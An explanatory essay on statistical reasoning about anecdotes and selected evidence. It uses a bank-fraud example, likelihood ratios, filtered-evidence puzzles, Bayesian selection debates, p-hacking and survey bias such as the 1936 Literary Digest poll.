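# How the source of evidence affects its weight: personal experience, random samples and lists of news stories

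## The question and the three kinds of source

People often judge how common something is, or whether it is getting worse, from a handful of true cases. The strength of this evidence depends partly on what happened in the cases and partly on how the person learned of them, so the same cases can be strong or weak evidence for a claim, or even evidence against it.

Suppose a new kind of bank fraud appeared last year, in which a caller poses as the bank's security staff and persuades the customer to move money to a "safe" account. A woman hears of five victims. In one version of the story, they are friends of hers, out of the hundred or so people she knows well. In another, a statistics office asked 1,000 adults chosen at random about fraud, and five said they had lost money this way. In the third, a stranger who thinks fraud is rampant in the country posts links to five news stories, each about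 a different victim. The cases are true in every version, and could even be the same five people. Five out of 1,000 randomly chosen adults suggests that about 0.5% of the country's adults have lost money this way. Five out of a hundred friends is 5%, which might mean that the fraud is very common or only that her friends all use the same bank. The five links can't be turned into a percentage, because nobody knows how many people the stories were drawn from.

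In an invented country of 100 million adults, the question is which of two rates is right. On the *common* hypothesis, the fraud hit 1% of adults last year, or 1 million cases. On the *rare* hypothesis, it hit 0.01%, or one adult in 10,000, for a total of 10,000 cases. (A case is one true instance of the thing the claim is about, and for simplicity nobody falls victim twice.) Two hypotheses a hundredfold apart keep the arithmetic easy, though the true rate could lie between them. Even on the rare hypothesis, there are about 27 new victims every day.

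### Four claims that cases can support

Someone who lists fraud victims may be trying to show that the fraud happens at all, that it is common, that it affects one group more than another, or that it is increasing. Each claim needs different evidence, but people switch between them in argument, often without noticing.

One solid case is enough to show that something happens. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, defended this view for the side effects of drugs, where doctors generally treat single reports as poor evidence. Some patients on the drug triamterene develop urinary stones made mostly or wholly of triamterene, and nobody needs a clinical trial to work out where such a stone came from. (A stone containing only a little of the drug proves less, since the drug may have settled on an existing stone.) But Aronson and Hauben add that measuring the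 size of the risk still takes separate data. Similarly, one proven case of a bank fraud shows that the fraud is not a myth, but it doesn't help us decide whether the rate is 1% or 0.01%, because there would be real victims either way.

Showing how common something is requires a rate, which is the number of cases divided by the number of people, or occasions, in which a case could have occurred. People who pass cases around usually leave out that second number, the denominator. *Anecdotes, Data, and the 300 Million Rule*, Kevin Drum's column in Mother Jones, argues that a country of 300 million people will supply an example of almost anything, every week if not every day. His case was American students who demand trigger warnings or safe spaces in some especially irritating way. A dozen such stories a year feels like a lot, but there are about 13 million students, so a dozen is roughly one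 per million. Drum did not conclude that the behaviour is rare, because the dozen may not be the full count. The people who spread the stories have no reason to reveal whether they found only those dozen or picked them from thousands.

The numerator also matters. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses its crime survey of England and Wales to publish both the number of crimes (incidents) and the share of people who were victims (prevalence). A man defrauded three times in a year adds three to the count of incidents but only one to the count of victims.

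A claim that one group is at greater risk than another needs a rate for each group. Suppose 30 of the 40 victims on a list are customers of one bank. If that bank holds three quarters of the country's accounts, 30 is the number to expect when its customers face the same risk as everyone else. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in its *Drug Adverse Event Overview* that many drugs appear often in side-effect reports simply because many people take them. A survey avoids this problem because its interviewers also talk to people who were not victims. From its survey for the year to March 2025, the ONS found that the odds of being a fraud victim were higher for women than for men, and higher for disabled people than for non-disabled people, after adjusting for a range of other factors.

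A trend claim (that a rate has risen or fallen between two periods) also needs two rates measured in the same way. The ONS estimated 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, up 11% on the year before, using a survey that is unaffected by changes in police record-keeping. Police figures are less reliable. Recorded robbery rose 10% over the same period, mainly because the police got better at recording robberies of businesses, while recorded robberies of personal property fell 7%. The FDA likewise thinks better reporting is the likely cause of the growth in its count of side effects.

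### Odds and likelihood ratios

Probability theory gives a way to work out how far a case should move somebody. It starts from the prior odds, which are the odds between two hypotheses before the evidence comes in. Suppose the woman in the example thinks the rare hypothesis four times as probable as the common one. Her prior odds on the common hypothesis are then 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Next comes the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds she should hold afterwards:

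posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Now somebody picks one adult at random from the whole country, and that adult turns out to be a victim. The chance of this was 1 in 100 under the common hypothesis and 1 in 10,000 under the rare one, so the likelihood ratio is 100. The posterior odds are 100 × 1/4 = 25 to 1 in favour of the common hypothesis, so this single case raises her probability for it from 20% to about 96%.

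Spencer Greenberg and Travis M., in *How to sort evidence from B.S.*, turn the ratio into an everyday question: how many times more likely is this observation if the hypothesis is true than if it is false? An answer above 1 supports the hypothesis, an answer below 1 counts against it, and an answer of exactly 1 means the observation is not evidence either way. Their example is Molly, a poker player whom the others suspect of cheating. A card on the floor next to her might be ten times as likely if she is cheating. The watch on her wrist is equally likely either way, so it is not evidence. Greenberg and M. warn against the temptation to ask instead whether an observation is consistent with the hypothesis, since even the watch is consistent with cheating.

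The five news links are much like the watch. If the fraud is common, reporters have a million victims to write about, and if it is rare, they have 10,000. Someone determined to find five stories will very probably find them in either country. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the woman should stay at about 20%. The stories may be harrowing and entirely true, but they were equally likely to turn up under both hypotheses. A longer list can have the same defect.

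So one and the same victim can be worth a factor of 100 or a factor of 1. What differs is the event whose probability is in question. "A person chosen by lot was a victim" is a surprising event if the fraud is rare. "Somebody who went looking for victims found one" is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* builds this into its notation. For two hypotheses h₁ and h₂, the likelihood ratio is

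P(e | h₁ and c and b) / P(e | h₂ and c and b)

where e is the evidence, c is the conditions under which somebody observed it, and b is background knowledge. These ratios, in the encyclopedia's words, "carry the full import of the evidence". Without c there is no way to work them out.

The ratio can also drop below 1. If the stranger had searched every newspaper in the country for a year, found only five stories and posted them all, the list would be evidence *against* the hypothesis that the fraud is common, even though every story was true. With a million victims, the search should have found far more.

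A high likelihood ratio does not settle a question alone, because the prior odds also matter. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a condition that affects one person in 15,000. An eye feature appears in 70% of people with the condition and 7% of everyone else, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Someone with the eye feature still has odds of only about 1 to 1,500 of having the condition.

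Nobody has exact numbers for most of this in daily life, but rough upper and lower bounds on the ratios are often enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A more serious limit is that the odds compare only the hypotheses somebody thought to include. If the real rate of the fraud is 0.1%, a calculation that includes only 1% and 0.01% will never give 0.1%, however good the evidence.

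### Where the cases come from

The woman's friends, the survey and the links are examples of three kinds of source. Personal experience covers what someone has lived through or heard directly from people they know. Systematic data come from applying a stated procedure to a defined population. The cleanest kind is a random sample, in which each member of the population has a known chance of inclusion that does not depend on the answer, so losing money to a fraudster does not change a person's chance of being called by the interviewer. A news list is a set of true news stories that somebody gathered to support a claim.

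In practice, the three kinds of source overlap. A friend's story about a fraud victim may come from the newspaper, in which case it belongs with the news. Someone who hears the story and then reads the article may think she knows of two victims when there is only one. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only when the pieces of evidence are independent, and a story and its retelling are not. Researchers also sometimes build a dataset by entering news reports in a spreadsheet. The dataset looks like any other, but it still reflects editors' choices about which stories to run.

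Official databases can mislead in a similar way. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, received 6.5 million reports of fraud, identity theft and other consumer problems in 2024. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) describes these as unverified consumer reports that are not based on a survey, so they cover only the cases that somebody chose to report. Databases of drug side effects have the same problem. The FDA replaced its old one with a new system in 2026, and users must accept a disclaimer before they can open it. According to the disclaimer, as quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, nobody can determine how often a side effect occurs from these reports alone, because people may under-report and the reports don't show how many people use the product.

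A source's reporting rule, meaning the process that determines which cases reach the person judging, therefore matters more than which of the three kinds the source belongs to.

### O'Callahan's ranking and the plural of "anecdote"

The programmer Robert O'Callahan ranks the three kinds of source in a short blog post, *Data > Personal Anecdotes > Media Anecdotes* (O'Callahan, 2016). He puts good statistics first. A friend's death in a plane crash is no reason to stop flying, because the overall figures show that flying is very safe. Most people who care about evidence would agree with that. He is more unusual in ranking personal experience, which he thinks people underrate, above the news media, in which he includes social media.

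His main reason is that outlets compete for sales and clicks, so they have to report the most extreme examples of anything they cover. Readers add their own bias through the sources they choose and their filter bubbles. The people someone deals with in person have not gone through that selection. Judging by the people he knows, O'Callahan thinks most people are not vicious and most Americans are not mad, even if online articles and comments suggest otherwise. He is also wary of data. He writes that science has some of the same incentives as the media, and that scientists are skilled at producing the results they and their peers want and often leave the rest unpublished.

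This argument from incentives is plausible but has no measurements behind it, so it is best to treat the ranking as a thesis to test. One weakness is that the order depends on the claim. If the fraud is rare, a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 90% chance of containing no victim, while a single well-documented news story proves that the fraud exists. News stories, at the bottom of the ranking, can therefore be better evidence that something happens than random samples, at the top. O'Callahan is also writing about bias, which is only part of the problem with personal experience. Personal experience is also a small sample, since most people know at most a few hundred others.

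The popular saying "the plural of anecdote is not data" reverses an older one, "the plural of anecdote is data". Fred Shapiro, a Yale librarian who edits a dictionary of quotations, asked the political scientist Raymond Wolfinger about the saying and posted the reply on a mailing list for students of American English, under the title *"Plural of anecdote is data" (Ray Wolfinger)* (Shapiro, 2004). Wolfinger remembered using the older version in a graduate seminar at Stanford in 1969 or 1970, after a student dismissed a simple factual statement as a mere anecdote.

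That is one man's memory some three decades on, but printed sources give it some support. The quotation site WIST (2020) traces the first printed use to a 1980 chapter on health care regulation by Roger Noll, who credited Wolfinger. By 1984 a law review article had credited Noll. The version with "not" has no known author. Dinkin (2004), in *the plural of anecdote is (not) data*, found it in a 1993 post to an online discussion group about the death penalty. Since then people have attributed it to the economist Roger Brinner, as CAUSEweb's *Quote* does, or to the doctor and writer Ben Goldacre. According to the blog Synapses, it probably began with Wolfinger, who said the reverse.

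Both versions are partly right. In a message reproduced by ronbutters (2010) in *Quote*, Garson O'Toole gave a one-line argument for each: a dataset is a collection of data points and every data point is an anecdote, but worthwhile data must also be collected systematically to keep bias out. In *The singular of data is anecdote*, Perfors also makes the first point and would settle for "the plural of anecdote is probably not data", while admitting that it isn't as catchy. The likelihood ratio gives a more exact answer than either slogan. Ten independent cases have a combined ratio of 1,024 if each is twice as probable on one hypothesis as on its rival, but a combined ratio of 1 if each is equally probable on both.

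## Find out how the cases were selected

When somebody hears about a case, she has not observed the case. She has observed that a source reported it, and this is the event whose probability she needs under each hypothesis. Write h for a hypothesis, such as "the fraud hit 1% of adults", and x for one complete way things could have gone, down to who lost money and who didn't. Then

P(report | h) = Σ P(x | h) × P(report | x)

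where the sum runs over every possible x. The first factor is how likely x is if the hypothesis is true. The second is the reporting rule, written as a probability: the chance that this source would have made exactly this report if x had happened. Dividing the sum for one hypothesis by the sum for its rival gives the likelihood ratio. If the source is truthful, P(report | x) is zero whenever the reported cases did not happen in x. Truthfulness settles nothing else about the rule, and most of the trouble comes from the part it leaves open.

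### Three heads in ten flips

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. A friend flips it ten times out of sight and then says, truthfully, that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. According to Yudkowsky, the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on why the friend mentioned those flips.

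Zack M. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, works out two of the possibilities. If the friend always reports flips 4, 6 and 9, however they land, each head is twice as probable from the heads-favouring coin as from the other. Three heads then give a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 0.50 to 0.89. If the friend instead names every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and each tail halves the ratio. The ratio is then 8/128, or 1 to 16, and the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.06.

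A friend who wants to make the coin look heads-favouring might use a different rule and report three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three. Ten flips produce three or more heads 99.7% of the time with the heads-favouring coin and 70.1% of the time with the other. The ratio is 0.997/0.701, or about 1.42, which gives a probability of 0.59 that the coin is heads-favouring. Small details of the rule matter. If the friend had named the *first* three heads, the listener could infer that flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were tails, which gives odds of 1 to 8, or a probability of 0.11.

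The Monty Hall problem has the same structure. In Yudkowsky's version, a game show has hidden money in one of three rooms. The contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. The chance of winning by switching to door 3 depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though the contestant sees the same empty room under each rule. Suppose the host always opens an empty room the contestant didn't pick, choosing at random if he has two to choose from. If the money is behind door 3, he has to open door 2, but if it is behind door 1, he opens door 2 only half the time. Door 3 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to have the money, and switching wins two times in three. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the remaining doors are at 50% each. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses.

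The listener can ignore the rule and simply treat the reported facts as facts if the source was equally likely to make this report in every situation where it would have been true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". When it holds, P(report | x) is the same number throughout the sum, in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The friend who always reports flips 4, 6 and 9 meets the condition, but Grünwald and Halpern write in *Updating Probabilities* that it holds "rather infrequently".

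Sometimes no rule for choosing what to reveal can meet this condition. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which somebody learns the result of a die roll and reveals either that it lies between 1 and 4 or that it lies between 3 and 6. If it is a 3 or a 4, both statements are true, and a coin toss decides between them. For a listener who hears "between 1 and 4", a 3 has a probability of 1/6, not the 1/4 it would have if all four numbers were equally likely, because half of all 3s would have led to the other statement. No other way of choosing would meet the condition either. A 1 always leads to the first statement and a 5 always leads to the second, so a 3 would always have to lead to both, but only one statement is revealed.

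### When nobody knows the rule

Listeners seldom know the rule. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the friend picked three flips blindly and that he picked three heads on purpose. These are the chances of hearing about three heads:

| | Coin favours heads | Coin favours tails |
|---|---|---|
| Three flips picked blindly | 0.296 | 0.037 |
| Three heads picked on purpose | 0.997 | 0.701 |
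| Even mixture of the two | 0.646 | 0.369 |

The ratio for the mixture is 0.646/0.369, about 1.75, which gives a probability of 0.64. This ratio is much closer to 1.42 than to 8 because the report is also evidence about the friend. Someone who picks flips blindly gets three heads only one time in six, averaged over the two coins, while someone who is trying to get them succeeds 85% of the time. The report therefore lowers the listener's belief in blind picking from 50% to 16%. Even if the listener starts out 90% confident that the friend picked blindly, the ratio is only about 3.5, so a 10% suspicion cuts the ratio by more than half from the original 8.

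Doubt about how a case was selected does more damage to evidence that would be very strong if the selection were random. In the fraud example, finding one victim by picking an adult at random favored the common hypothesis by a factor of 100. Now suppose the woman hears that somebody picked one adult at random and found a victim, but she thinks there is a 1% chance that this person went looking for a victim. Under the common hypothesis, the chance of the report is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.020. Under the rare hypothesis, it is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.010. The ratio falls from 100 to just under 2, so her probability for the common hypothesis rises from 20% to only 33%, instead of the 96% it would reach if she were sure the pick was random. This happens because, if the fraud is rare, a random pick finds a victim only once in 10,000 times, so even a 1% chance of deliberate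 selection explains the report better.

Davis stresses that selection can badly mislead a listener who is wrong about the reporting rule, though it never misleads one who knows it. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time still produces about 100 tails in 10,000 flips. A reporter whom everyone believes to be impartial could truthfully report only those tails and persuade people that the coin hardly ever lands heads.

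Comparing sources helps if only a few are selective, because their reports will differ from the rest, but it helps much less if they all select in the same direction. Davis imagines a city where the facts favour the Blue party, the Green party or neither equally often, but where people punish anyone who reports more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones. Honest residents therefore keep to that limit. A newcomer who assumes their reports are representative will think that Green facts are three times as common as Blue ones, and will become surer of this after asking more residents. Davis made up the numbers and tells readers to be sceptical about how far the model applies, but the proposed remedy still seems sound. People who can't stop selecting can at least say how they select, so that others can correct for it.

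### Total evidence and black crows

Philosophers call the general principle the requirement of total evidence. A judgement of probability should rest on everything a person knows, including how she came to know it. Ignoring this requirement causes problems even for a rule as plausible as "a black raven supports the hypothesis that all ravens are black".

The philosopher Carl Hempel had derived a paradox from that rule. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A white shoe is neither black nor a raven, so by the same rule it supports the second statement, and therefore also the first, even though nobody would study ravens by looking at shoes.

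Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, replied that the rule itself is false and gave an example with crows. Suppose we know that we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 crows, all black, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random from all the birds in our world, and it is a black crow. That was about ten times as likely in the second world, so the black crow is strong evidence that *not* all crows are black.

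The result depends on the method of sampling. If somebody had picked at random from the crows alone, a black one would have been certain in the first world and 1,000/1,001 likely in the second, which favours "all crows are black" by a hair. If somebody had gone out to fetch a black crow, success was certain in both worlds and the bird would show nothing. Good's formula separates the two things that the random bird tells us:

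W(H : black crow) = W(H : crow) + W(H : black | crow)

Here W is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis H that all crows are black. The last term is never negative, because a crow is at least as likely to be black if H is true as if it is false. But the term before it, for finding a crow at all, can be negative and much larger in magnitude.

In *The White Shoe: No Red Herring*, Hempel (1967) did not accept this. His rule was about the statement "this is a crow and it is black", considered without any other information, whereas Good's evidence also included the make-up of the two worlds and the random draw. Hempel agreed that adding information can turn evidence for a claim into evidence against it. This is a fair defence of his rule, but it also limits the rule's usefulness, because nobody ever receives an instance in isolation. The crow, or the fraud victim, always comes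 to someone's attention in some way, and Good's example shows that which way the evidence points can depend on how that happened.

### Does selection matter to a Bayesian?

However, one respectable position in statistics, which Philip Dawid argued for in 1994, is that selection makes no difference to a Bayesian, meaning someone who starts from prior probabilities and updates them as the woman does. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) quotes him as saying that the Bayesian's conclusions are "already fully conditioned on the data", so they are the same whether someone chose the quantity of interest in advance or picked it after seeing the results.

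The coin example shows what is right about this. If the listener can see all ten flips, three heads and seven tails, the ratio is 1 to 16. It stays the same if the friend then circles the heads in red, because his choice of what to emphasise depends only on flips she has already taken into account.

*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) describes a less obvious case, in which picking the best result calls for no extra correction. Senn simulated 1,000 experiments in which a laboratory tests ten similar drugs. The true effects came from a known bell curve with variance 1, and the measurement noise had variance 4. In half of the runs he picked a drug at random, and in the other half he picked the best performer. The correct estimate of a drug's true effect should be a fifth of its measured effect. The simulated fraction was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the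 best performers, so the same correction worked for both. The best performer was probably luckier than a drug picked in advance, but the prior (the known bell curve) already allows for luck by pulling every high result towards the average.

This depends on the drugs' effects being independent draws from a distribution the analyst already knows. If the drugs belong to a chemical family whose average effect is unknown, an analyst who doesn't see the results for the other nine loses information about the family, and therefore about the winner.

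In *Posterior-Hacking*, Simonsohn (2014) argued that selective reporting can mislead Bayesian methods too. One of his examples was an absurd result he and two colleagues had produced deliberately, that listening to a Beatles song made students almost a year and a half younger. They got it by checking the data early, dropping one of the groups and choosing a convenient variable to adjust for. A Bayesian analysis of the reported numbers supported the effect as strongly as the conventional analysis did. Simonsohn also simulated researchers who used four such tricks to study an effect that did not exist. They had a 20.1% chance of passing a conventional test that should give a false positive only 1% of the time, and a 20.8% chance of getting data at least three times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not.

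The mathematics of the reply is in Giordano (2025), *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*. (P-hacking means trying different analyses or samples until one gives the desired result.) Suppose a dishonest assistant repeats a noisy measurement of some quantity θ until a reading lands very close to 20, and then hands over only that reading. Taken at face value, it says that θ is about 20. But the analyst sees a reading x only if it falls in a narrow window C around 20, so its correct probability is

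P(x | θ, selection) = P(x | θ) / P(a reading falls in C | θ)

If θ is far from 20, a reading near 20 is very unlikely, but so is any reading that the assistant would have kept. These two improbabilities cancel almost exactly, so the analyst should believe what she believed before. Giordano adds that the classic 1963 paper behind the claim that Bayesians needn't care when a researcher stops collecting data covered only stopping rules that were certain to be satisfied eventually. The only exception it offered was a facetious one, about a naturalist whom lions chased away from a watering hole before he could count how many drank there.

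*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2018) shows why both sides' calculations are correct. Suppose students' true ability follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, exam scores equal ability plus noise with the same variance, and only students who score above 0 get into college. A college professor whose student scored 1 should estimate his ability at 0.5, just as she would without the admission rule. A high-school teacher, who has students of every ability but may use only scores high enough for college admission, should estimate 0.10 from the same score.

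The professor never meets a student who fails, so both the student's ability and his score drop out of the professor's problem, whereas the teacher loses only the score. For the teacher, it is as though each student could retake the exam in secret until he passed, so that even a weak student would eventually get a good result. Rasines and Young describe the teacher's situation as drawing the parameter once and then drawing data until some of it is selected. Dawid's conclusion holds in the professor's situation, and Giordano's calculation applies to the teacher's, since the assistant keeps measuring the same θ.

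The fraud question is like the teacher's. The country has one rate, and anyone collecting stories can keep looking until they have enough, so the woman has to allow for selection. If she instead asked how much one particular victim had really lost, given his own estimate and good knowledge of how such losses are distributed, she would be in the professor's position. It wouldn't matter then that the stranger had chosen him because his estimate was so high.

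Even then, she has to know the distribution well. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities and picked out the 932 with the most striking measurements. Ranges that should contain the truth 95% of the time did so for 95.3% of the selected quantities if the analyst knew the true distribution, but for only 65.4% if the analyst used a vague prior. Analysts also often can't tell which of the two situations they are in. Rasines and Young suggest making the correction anyway, which seems right for anyone reading a list that somebody else compiled.

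### Too hard, or too easy

One objection is that nobody can do these calculations. LessWrong, the forum where Davis's essay appeared, lists a 2020 post by Abram Demski titled *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* on its *Filtered Evidence* page. The difficulty is computational, and the coin example shows its scale. Ten flips can land in 1,024 ways, and for each of these a truthful friend could reveal any of 1,024 different sets of flips. A reporting rule specifies which set he would reveal in each case, so there are 1,024 to the power of 1,024 possible rules, a number with more than 3,000 digits, before allowing for randomness in his choices.

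In practice people have to compare two or three plausible selection rules, as in the table above, and hope that the real one is similar to one of them. This is often enough to tell a ratio near 1 from a ratio near 100, but not to distinguish ratios that are close together. It fails if the source selected cases in a way the listener hasn't thought of.

Yudkowsky warns against the opposite mistake of using "that argument was filtered" as an all-purpose excuse for ignoring unwelcome evidence. Someone who has followed a controversy for years probably already knows the best arguments on her own side. When an opponent presents a one-sided case, she has no reason to suppose that there are more facts in her favour that she hasn't heard, and she still has to answer the opponent's facts. Yudkowsky thinks suspicion is more appropriate when someone is hearing about a question for the first time and from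 one side only. Even then, suspicion is usually a reason to give the evidence less weight, and dismissing it entirely requires a specific account of how it was selected.

How far to shrink it depends on what the listener expected. The philosopher Bernhard Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, imagines a juror who has just heard the prosecution. The case was fairly compelling, but the juror knew that the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts, and these were no stronger than one would expect from a prosecutor. So far, then, they don't favour guilt. If the defence turns out to be weaker than expected, the juror should come to think that the defendant is probably guilty. (Economists who model strategic disclosure go a step further, and ask what a self-interested speaker would choose to reveal to a listener who reasons like this.)

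Salow uses the example to argue that nobody can knowingly bias her own inquiry. Someone who knows she is reading only one side's books should already have allowed for the kind of facts they contain. She will move towards that side only if the facts support it more strongly than she expected, so she can't expect in advance that the books will move her that way.

The same rule applies to the coin example, where the friend can make a small rise in the listener's probability likely only by risking a large fall. If he reports three heads whenever he can, and otherwise reports however many there are, he will report three about 85% of the time. The listener's probability that the coin favours heads then rises from 0.50 to 0.59. The other 15% of the time he reports fewer, and the probability falls to 0.01. Weighted by how often each happens, the two results average exactly 0.50 before rounding.

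### Questions to ask about a source

The most useful question is what the source would have reported if the claim were false. The stranger with five links about bank fraud would still have sent five links about bank fraud. Other useful questions are how many cases the person looked through, whether a case pointing the other way would have made the list, and who decided how long the list should be. Often one can ask the person directly. Salow's argument provides a check on the answers, because someone who can predict which way a source will move her beliefs on average hasn't yet allowed for how it selects cases.

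Examining the reported cases is a poor substitute for asking how they were collected. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2026) proves that some kinds of selective reporting in scientific papers leave no trace in the pattern of published results, however many papers one collects. Other kinds do leave a trace, such as a suspicious number of findings just past the threshold for statistical significance, and researchers have long looked for such patterns.

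In one of Faridani's examples, each researcher analyses an effect twice and reports the larger result. The true effects vary from study to study along a standard bell curve. Each published result is then the sum of one number drawn from that curve (the true effect) and the larger of two others (the noise). A literature without this selection would look identical if its true effects were distributed like the larger of two bell-curve numbers and its noise like a single one, because that only swaps the distributions of the two parts being added.

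In another, an editor publishes each result with a probability equal to the chance, given the data, that the true effect is positive. The journal then looks exactly as it would if every effect in it were positive and honestly reported, although a third of them are negative. Suspicious patterns are still worth taking seriously, but their absence is only weak evidence of honest reporting. A list of five fraud stories gives readers even less to examine than a journal does.

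If the rule remains unknown, one can turn the problem around and ask how lopsided the search would have to be to overturn the conclusion. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, provide a test of this for political scientists who study single historical events. Let θ be the share of all the evidence out there that favours the researcher's hypothesis. Let ω be the tilt of the search, so that with ω = 2 the researcher is twice as likely to find any given favourable item as any given unfavourable one. The chance that an item she finds is favourable is then

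ωθ / (ωθ + 1 − θ)

Favourable items make up a share θ of the pool and turn up at a relative rate of ω, while the rest make up 1 − θ and turn up at a rate of 1. With a tilt of ω = 3, an evenly split pool would yield favourable items three quarters of the time.

López and colleagues invent an example in which a researcher wants to know whether elites helped an autocrat to power or weak institutions failed to stop him. Nine of the researcher's twelve documents and interviews point to the elites. López and colleagues use θ for the share of all the evidence that points to the elites. They take the first hypothesis to mean that θ is more than half, and the rival to mean that it is half or less. If they give equal weight to every value of θ within each range, the nine-to-three split is 20.67 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the rival. If they instead give the rival its most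 favourable value, θ = ½, the ratio is only 2.73. They reject the rival here because their rule requires the first ratio to be at least 20 and the second to be above 1.

Then they increase ω until the decision changes, which happens at 1.01, when the search is just 1% more likely to find favourable items. Such a small tilt is enough because 20.67 was barely over the threshold. The evidence still has weight at that point, but it weakens quickly as the tilt grows. With a tilt of 2, the same formula brings 20.67 down to about 2.9. If one of the nine documents is a secret memo so revealing that the researcher counts it as ten items, the decision stays the same for any tilt up to 2.33. The test can't show whether the search was tilted, but it gives the researcher and her critics a definite number to argue about, using what they know about the archives and about who agreed to an interview.

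The same formula works for the bank fraud. If the true rate is 0.01%, a survey would show 1% only if the interviewers were about 100 times as likely to reach each victim as each non-victim. It's hard to see how a statistics office could introduce that much bias by accident, but newspapers do select this way every day because they have no reason to run a story about someone who wasn't defrauded.

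## Reading a random sample or other systematic data

When a statistics office asks randomly chosen adults whether they have been victims of a crime, every adult has the same chance of getting a call, and the office records every yes and no. A reader can therefore turn the answers into a rate. Victims may still pick up the phone more or less often than other people, and some people will answer wrongly. For a rare crime, the wrong answers distort the rate more.

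### Why a thousand people are enough

Suppose the fraud hit 1% of adults and the office questions 1,000 of them. It should find about ten victims, give or take some luck. The usual measure of this luck is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth. For a share p in a random sample of n people, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is 1% and n is 1,000, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points. About 19 samples in 20 will then show a rate within two standard errors of the true rate, between 0.4% and 1.6%. To halve the standard error, the office would have to question four times as many people.

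The formula doesn't include the size of the population, here 100 million adults. Strictly, one should multiply the result by √(1 − n/N), where N is the population size, but here that factor is 0.999995. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) compares sampling to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred it well, a spoonful is enough, however big the pot. Choosing people at random has the same effect as stirring.

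The standard error measures only the error that comes from chance in drawing a sample. In 1936 the Literary Digest, an American weekly, mailed about 10 million cards asking people how they would vote for president. It had predicted the winner of the previous five elections, according to the teaching website History Matters. Nearly 2.4 million cards came back, and the magazine predicted that the Republican, Alf Landon, would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 54% to 41%. Roosevelt won with 61%. Excluding minor candidates, his share was 42.9% in the poll and 62.5% in the election, a gap of 19.6 points. The standard error for that many cards is about 0.03 points, so the poll missed by about 600 standard errors.

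Most of the *Literary Digest* poll's error came from differences between the people who replied and those who didn't, according to Lusinchi (2012), *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*. Textbooks usually attribute the error to the mailing list, which came mainly from telephone directories and car registrations and so favoured richer people in the middle of the Depression. Lusinchi used a Gallup poll from May 1937 that had asked people how they voted and whether they had received a card and sent it back. He adjusted the answers to fit the election result and found that about 54% of people with a car or a telephone had backed Roosevelt, as had 56.6% of the people on the magazine's list. The list accounted for 5.9 points of the error, and the difference between those who replied and those who didn't accounted for 13.7. Nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their cards,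 compared with only a fifth of Roosevelt's.

The split between these two causes is uncertain. Peverill Squire, who analyzed the same Gallup poll in a 1988 study, attributed 11 points of the error to the list and 7 to the missing replies. Only 764 people in the poll said they had received a card, and 64% of them claimed to have returned it, when the true return rate was 24%. But both men concluded that the magazine would have picked the right winner if everyone on its list had replied.

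### Meng's identity

Meng found an exact formula for errors of this kind. Let X be 1 for each fraud victim in the population and 0 for everyone else. Let R be 1 for each person whose answer is in the data and 0 for everyone else. Write E for an average over the whole population. E(X) is then the true rate, and E(R) is f, the share of the population in the data. The product RX is 1 only for victims who are in the data, so the rate that the data show is E(RX)/E(R). The error is the difference between this and the truth:

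E(RX)/E(R) − E(X) = [E(RX) − E(R)E(X)] / E(R)

The top of the fraction on the right is the covariance of R and X, which equals their correlation, ρ, multiplied by their two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of √(f(1 − f)). Call the standard deviation of X σ. The top is then ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing by f gives

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

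Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is positive if victims are more likely than other people to get into the data and negative if they are less likely. Since the derivation is only algebra, the formula holds for any data set, random or not, as long as the answers in it are true. X can also be a quantity such as the amount of money lost.

A correlation that looks negligible can badly distort an estimate. Suppose the fraud hit 1% of adults, and a consumer website invites everyone to fill in a form. 1% of non-victims and 2% of victims respond. The site collects about a million answers and shows a fraud rate of 1.98%, almost double the true rate, although the correlation ρ between being a victim and responding is only 0.01.

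One way to express the damage is the effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate. A random sample of n people has a typical squared error of about σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives

effective size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

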